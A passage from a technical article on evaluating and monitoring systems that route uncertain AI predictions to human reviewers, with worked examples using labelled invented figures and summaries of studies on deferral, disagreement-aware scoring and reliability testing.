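A more serious flaw is that the curve leaves out whoever handles the remaining cases. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, a paper from the 2024 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, Konuk, Welch and colleagues show that such a curve makes it look best for the model to abstain every time. Their alternative adds the model's errors on the cases it keeps to the doctors' errors on the cases it refers. These invented figures for 1,000 scans show the difference:

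| Scans referred to doctors | Model's errors | Model's selective risk | Doctors' errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% | 0 | 200 |
| 250 | 90 | 12% | 55 | 145 |
| 500 | 40 | 8% | 95 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 0 | None accepted | 150 | 150 |

To minimize the combined errors of the model and the doctors, the hospital should refer about half the scans, because the doctors do worse than the model on the 500 easiest. Counting only the model's errors would favor referring every scan.

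Konuk and colleagues tested this on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients. About 14 doctors had assessed each exam, and the correct diagnosis came from tissue analysis. With a suitable threshold, every combination of model and doctors beat both the doctors and the model alone. The F1 score falls with both missed cancers and false alarms. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combination's F1 score was about 4% higher than that of either the doctors or the model alone, and the combination needed 75% less of the doctors' time.

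The best share of patients to refer varied widely. At familiar hospitals, one type of ensemble did best when it referred 40% of patients, and an ordinary network with recalibrated probabilities did best when it referred 5%. That network had unremarkable scores on the standard measures, including AURC, but did best when the evaluation included the doctors' decisions. No uncertainty measure, including separate epistemic and aleatoric scores, was clearly best overall.

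These gains are probably optimistic. The researchers report results at the coverage that performed best, but a hospital must choose its threshold in advance. They also warn that a threshold chosen at one hospital may not suit another. The doctors' assessments came from existing records, not from a queue of referred patients.

### An example with 10,000 cases

Suppose a system sorts 10,000 cases into the four groups and applies the response that Mukherjee and colleagues propose for each. A reviewer handles the current high-epistemic cases until the training data arrives. The error rates below are invented. The model is wrong on 1% of low-low cases, 35% of high-epistemic cases, 25% of high-aleatoric cases and 50% of high-high cases. Review cuts the error rate on high-epistemic cases to 5% but leaves the rate on high-aleatoric cases at 25%.

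| Group | Cases | Errors by the model alone | Response | Errors after routing | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-low | 7,000 | 70 | Automate | 70 | 0 |
| High-epistemic | 1,000 | 350 | Review | 50 | 1,000 |
| High-aleatoric | 1,500 | 375 | Review | 375 | 1,500 |
| High-high | 500 | 250 | Decline | No answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **1,045** | | **495** | **2,500** |

Routing corrects 300 of the 795 errors the model alone would make on the 9,500 cases that get an answer. The error rate falls from 10.5% of all cases to 5.2% of answered cases, but this drop also includes 250 errors that disappear only because the system declines the high-high cases.

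All 300 corrections come from the high-epistemic group. If the system automates the high-aleatoric group instead of sending it to reviewers, it still makes 495 errors but needs only 1,000 reviews, 1,500 (60%) fewer than before.

The benefit also depends on how reviewers behave. If they rely too heavily on the model's suggestions and make 120 errors instead of 50 on the cases with high epistemic uncertainty, the total rises to 565, and routing corrects 230 errors instead of 300.

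The error count leaves out three things that could change the decision. The first is that the model would have answered half of the 500 declined cases correctly. With the costs from the review-site example (1 for an error and 0.30 for a missing answer), declining these cases costs 150, while answering them would cost 250. Declining would be worse if a missing answer cost more than 0.50.

The count also treats all errors as equally harmful. If ten of the 70 low-low errors were missed cancers, each as harmful as 20 false alarms, and the other 60 were false alarms, the missed cancers would do more than three times as much harm as the false alarms.

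Finally, the error count doesn't include the benefits of recording a disagreement or giving someone a decision they can appeal. Unless the organisation assigns a value to those benefits, it would cancel the 1,500 reviews on the basis of the error count alone.

### What to compare the system with

Almost any use of competent reviewers would do better than the model alone, so the table adds the other comparisons a fair test needs. Every system declines the same 500 cases, and every router gets 1,000 reviews. For the last row, suppose that people are also wrong on 1% of low-low cases.

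| System | Reviews | Errors in 9,500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No routing | 0 | 795 |
| Random routing | 1,000 | 763 |
| Total uncertainty, if it can't tell the two middle groups apart | 1,000 | 675 |
| Total uncertainty, if it ranks cases by their true error rates | 1,000 | 495 |
| Two uncertainties | 1,000 | 495 |
| People alone | 9,500 | 495 |

Random routing shows how much of the gain comes from having reviewers at all. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* notes that the expected accuracy of random routing lies on a straight line between the model's accuracy and the expert's. A router whose accuracy falls below that line is choosing cases less well than random selection would.

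The two rows for total uncertainty show why this comparison matters most for the four-way scheme. If total uncertainty reflects the true error rates, ranking by it puts the high-high cases first, then the high-epistemic cases, then the high-aleatoric cases, which leads to the same decisions as using two scores. Separate scores help when that order changes. If the model were wrong on 40% of high-aleatoric cases, ranking by total uncertainty would use all 1,000 reviews on them and correct no errors. Routing with two accurate scores would still correct 300.

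People alone do as well as the routed system here, so routing saves work but doesn't improve accuracy. In practice, this comparison may overstate human accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating human performance as constant when fatigue can lower it. Reviewers who are 95% accurate on 1,000 difficult cases may not stay that accurate through 9,500. Comparisons at equal workload should also match review time, because contested cases can take longer than unfamiliar ones.

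### Scoring cases that have no single right label

In the example, reviewers were wrong on 25% of the high-aleatoric cases. If the answer key is a majority vote, that figure may only mean that a quarter of competent people disagree with the majority.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that when 60% of experts choose the majority label, another expert from the same population will match it 60% of the time. That expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority label on at least 80 of 100 such cases. A low score on contested cases is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement.

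Contested cases can also hide differences in skill. Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, and compared Gemini 3 with three other radiologists. One task was to say whether an X-ray showed a medical device. When all five labellers agreed, the three radiologists were right 98% of the time and the model 72%. When only three of the five agreed, the figures were 67% and 62%. On contested images alone, the model would have seemed nearly as accurate as the radiologists.

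They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of cases and labels behind each figure. However, their claim that any classifier should expect 60% accuracy on cases with 60% agreement is too strong. It holds for a person who gives one opinion drawn from the same distribution of labels, but a model that always predicted the majority label would score 100%.

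For a high-aleatoric group, a builder can score a sample as follows:

1. Collect several independent labels per case, from people who don't see the system's answer.
2. Give each answer the share of people who chose it. On a review that splits readers 60–40, "positive" earns 0.6 and "negative" earns 0.4.
3. Subtract that from the best score any single answer could earn. "Positive" loses nothing and "negative" loses 0.2, which is the reducible loss from the cost rule.
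4. If the system can output "mixed" or a set of probabilities, compare that with the readers' shares instead.
5. Send some cases through the process twice, with different reviewers, and count how often the decision changes.

The third step avoids blaming a system for disagreement it can't remove. The fifth measures consistency, which an accuracy score can't show.

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) handle disagreement by estimating each annotator's pattern of mistakes and giving the system its expected credit on each item. They do this because a majority vote ignores differences in reliability and can make rankings change with the choice of annotators. Their method assumes that each item has a hidden correct answer, so it suits annotators who lack knowledge better than annotators who hold different opinions.

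### Testing a routing policy before use

The READY framework, which Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, developed at Scale AI, tests a model together with its reviewers. The builder sets a reliability target, finds the least expensive review policy that meets it on one set of cases, freezes that policy and tests it on another set. If the model keeps a share c of the cases and gets a share a of them right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, then

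reliability = c · a + (1 − c) · h

The policy qualifies only if a 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. A builder who changes the policy after seeing the test results needs new test cases.

Chatrath and colleagues tested this on 16 AI systems, using 750 clinical audit questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Each system output a confidence level with each answer, and answers below a threshold went to review. The target was 76%.

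| System | Accuracy alone | Share sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Can't qualify |

The first two systems are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more reviews because its stated confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 is the most accurate of the three, and its estimated reliability is above the target, but the lower bound of that estimate is below it. Even perfect reviewers couldn't make the policy meet the target, because they would see only 10.9% of the cases.

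Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, whichever cases they received. Nobody reviewed any cases in the study. They also report the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each policy would still qualify. If a hospital's reviewers were right on 75% of referred cases, the Sonnet policy would still qualify, but the GPT-5.4 policy would not.

The share of cases sent to review at a single target is also a noisy measure, because some systems use so few distinct confidence values that a small change in the threshold moves many cases at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and could meet the target only by sending every case to review. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and a better confidence signal, but its nearest available threshold overshot the target, so it needed review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3. Chatrath and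 colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. They tested only one confidence score, so the study doesn't show whether separating two types of uncertainty would reduce reviews further.

### Measuring what deferring changed

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, ask how much more accurate the deferred cases are because a person decided them. If the system has also recorded the model's unused answers, the calculation is simple:

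effect of deferring = people's accuracy on deferred cases − model's accuracy on the same cases

The overall gain in accuracy is this effect multiplied by the share of cases deferred, so it can hide wasted reviews. In the 10,000-case example, reviewing only the high-epistemic group has an effect of 30 percentage points per deferred case. Also reviewing the high-aleatoric group lowers the effect to 12 points, but the overall gain on the 9,500 answered cases is 3.2 points either way.

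When the model's answers on deferred cases are unavailable, for instance to an outside auditor, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and below the deferral threshold. Those cases should be nearly alike except in who decided them, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold measures the effect of deferring there. The system should defer more cases if people do better than the model at the threshold and the improvement is worth more than a review costs, and fewer if people do worse. The method can't measure the effect on cases far from the threshold, and it needs many cases close to it. In their tests on real data, many estimates were too uncertain to be useful.

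Palomba and colleagues applied the framework to seven deferral methods and five datasets. With galaxy photographs, the system's accuracy rose when it deferred 10% or 20% of images, but the effect on the deferred images was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With chest X-rays, deferring 20% of cases raised accuracy on men's deferred X-rays by about 26 percentage points, while the effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. They conclude that deferring benefits men but not women. The result is worth investigating, but showing that the effect differs between the groups would require testing the difference directly.

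Deferring one case may affect how people decide another, although the framework assumes it doesn't. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Participants were right on 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but on only 62% when 90% were. The researchers suspect that people expect a mixture of answers and begin to doubt themselves after giving the same one many times.

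Routing can produce queues this uneven. In a chest X-ray dataset where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, methods that deferred about 10% of all cases deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. A builder should therefore measure reviewers' accuracy again whenever the mix of cases in the queue changes. Telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven could also help, though Pesenti and colleagues didn't test this.

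### Monitoring the system in use

A test before launch describes one model, one team and one stream of cases. Afterwards, the operator can compare five kinds of figures with their values at launch, every day or week:

| What to track | Change | Possible meaning | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in each group | More high-epistemic cases | New kinds of input | Read a sample and look for a source of training data |
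| | More high-aleatoric cases | Inputs carry less information, such as blurred scans | Check the camera, form or data feed |
| | More low-low cases | Easier cases, or an overconfident model | Audit more automated cases |
| Errors in the random audit | Rise | Automation has become less safe | Apply the stopping rule |
| Reviewer overrides | Rise | The model is getting worse, or reviewers have changed their standard | Have a second person check the disagreements |
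| | Fall | The model has improved, or reviewers are approving without checking | Insert cases with known model errors |
| Waiting times | Rise | Too many deferrals or too few staff | Add staff or defer the least useful cases less often |
| Results by subgroup | One group gets more errors, refusals or delays | The average is hiding a problem | Audit that group separately |

If reviewers don't see the model's answer, the operator can count an override whenever a reviewer's decision differs from the stored answer. The same report should include the mix of labels in the review queue, because it affects reviewers' accuracy.

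These figures can mislead when read alone. A rise in the share of low-low cases from 70% to 80%, with fewer overrides and a shorter queue, could mean that retraining succeeded or that the model has become confident about cases it gets wrong. The random audit is the only way to tell which has happened.

Feedback from reviewers also arrives late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that learn only from the cases they defer, and only after a person has reviewed them. A growing queue then delays the evidence that something is wrong, so the operator shouldn't wait for reviewers' results before acting on a change in the inputs.

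The operator should stop automation if audits find a rise in errors among automated cases, because no later step will catch those errors. The operator should write down the stopping rule before launch. In the 10,000-case example, the expected error rate for low-low cases is 1%, or about three errors in 300 random checks. A rule that stops automation at eight errors would give a false alarm in about 1% of such batches and would detect a rise to 4% about nine times in ten. Where a single error can be catastrophic, one confirmed error may justify a pause while someone finds the cause. The operator should also stop automation if the audit stops running, since the automated cases would then go unchecked.

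The operator also needs a plan for stopping automation. In the example, reviewers handle 2,500 cases, and ending automation would send them 7,000 more. If the errors are concentrated in one language, hospital or type of scanner, the operator can stop automation for those cases alone. Otherwise, it can return to an earlier model that passed the same test, or hold the less urgent cases until people can decide them.

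Operators may also need to retest the system after deliberate changes. Under READY's rules, a new reliability target or review cost requires only a recalculation from stored records. A new definition of success requires rescoring the stored answers, if the records contain enough detail. A new model, tool or population of cases requires running the whole test again, including the part on cases that nobody used to choose the policy.
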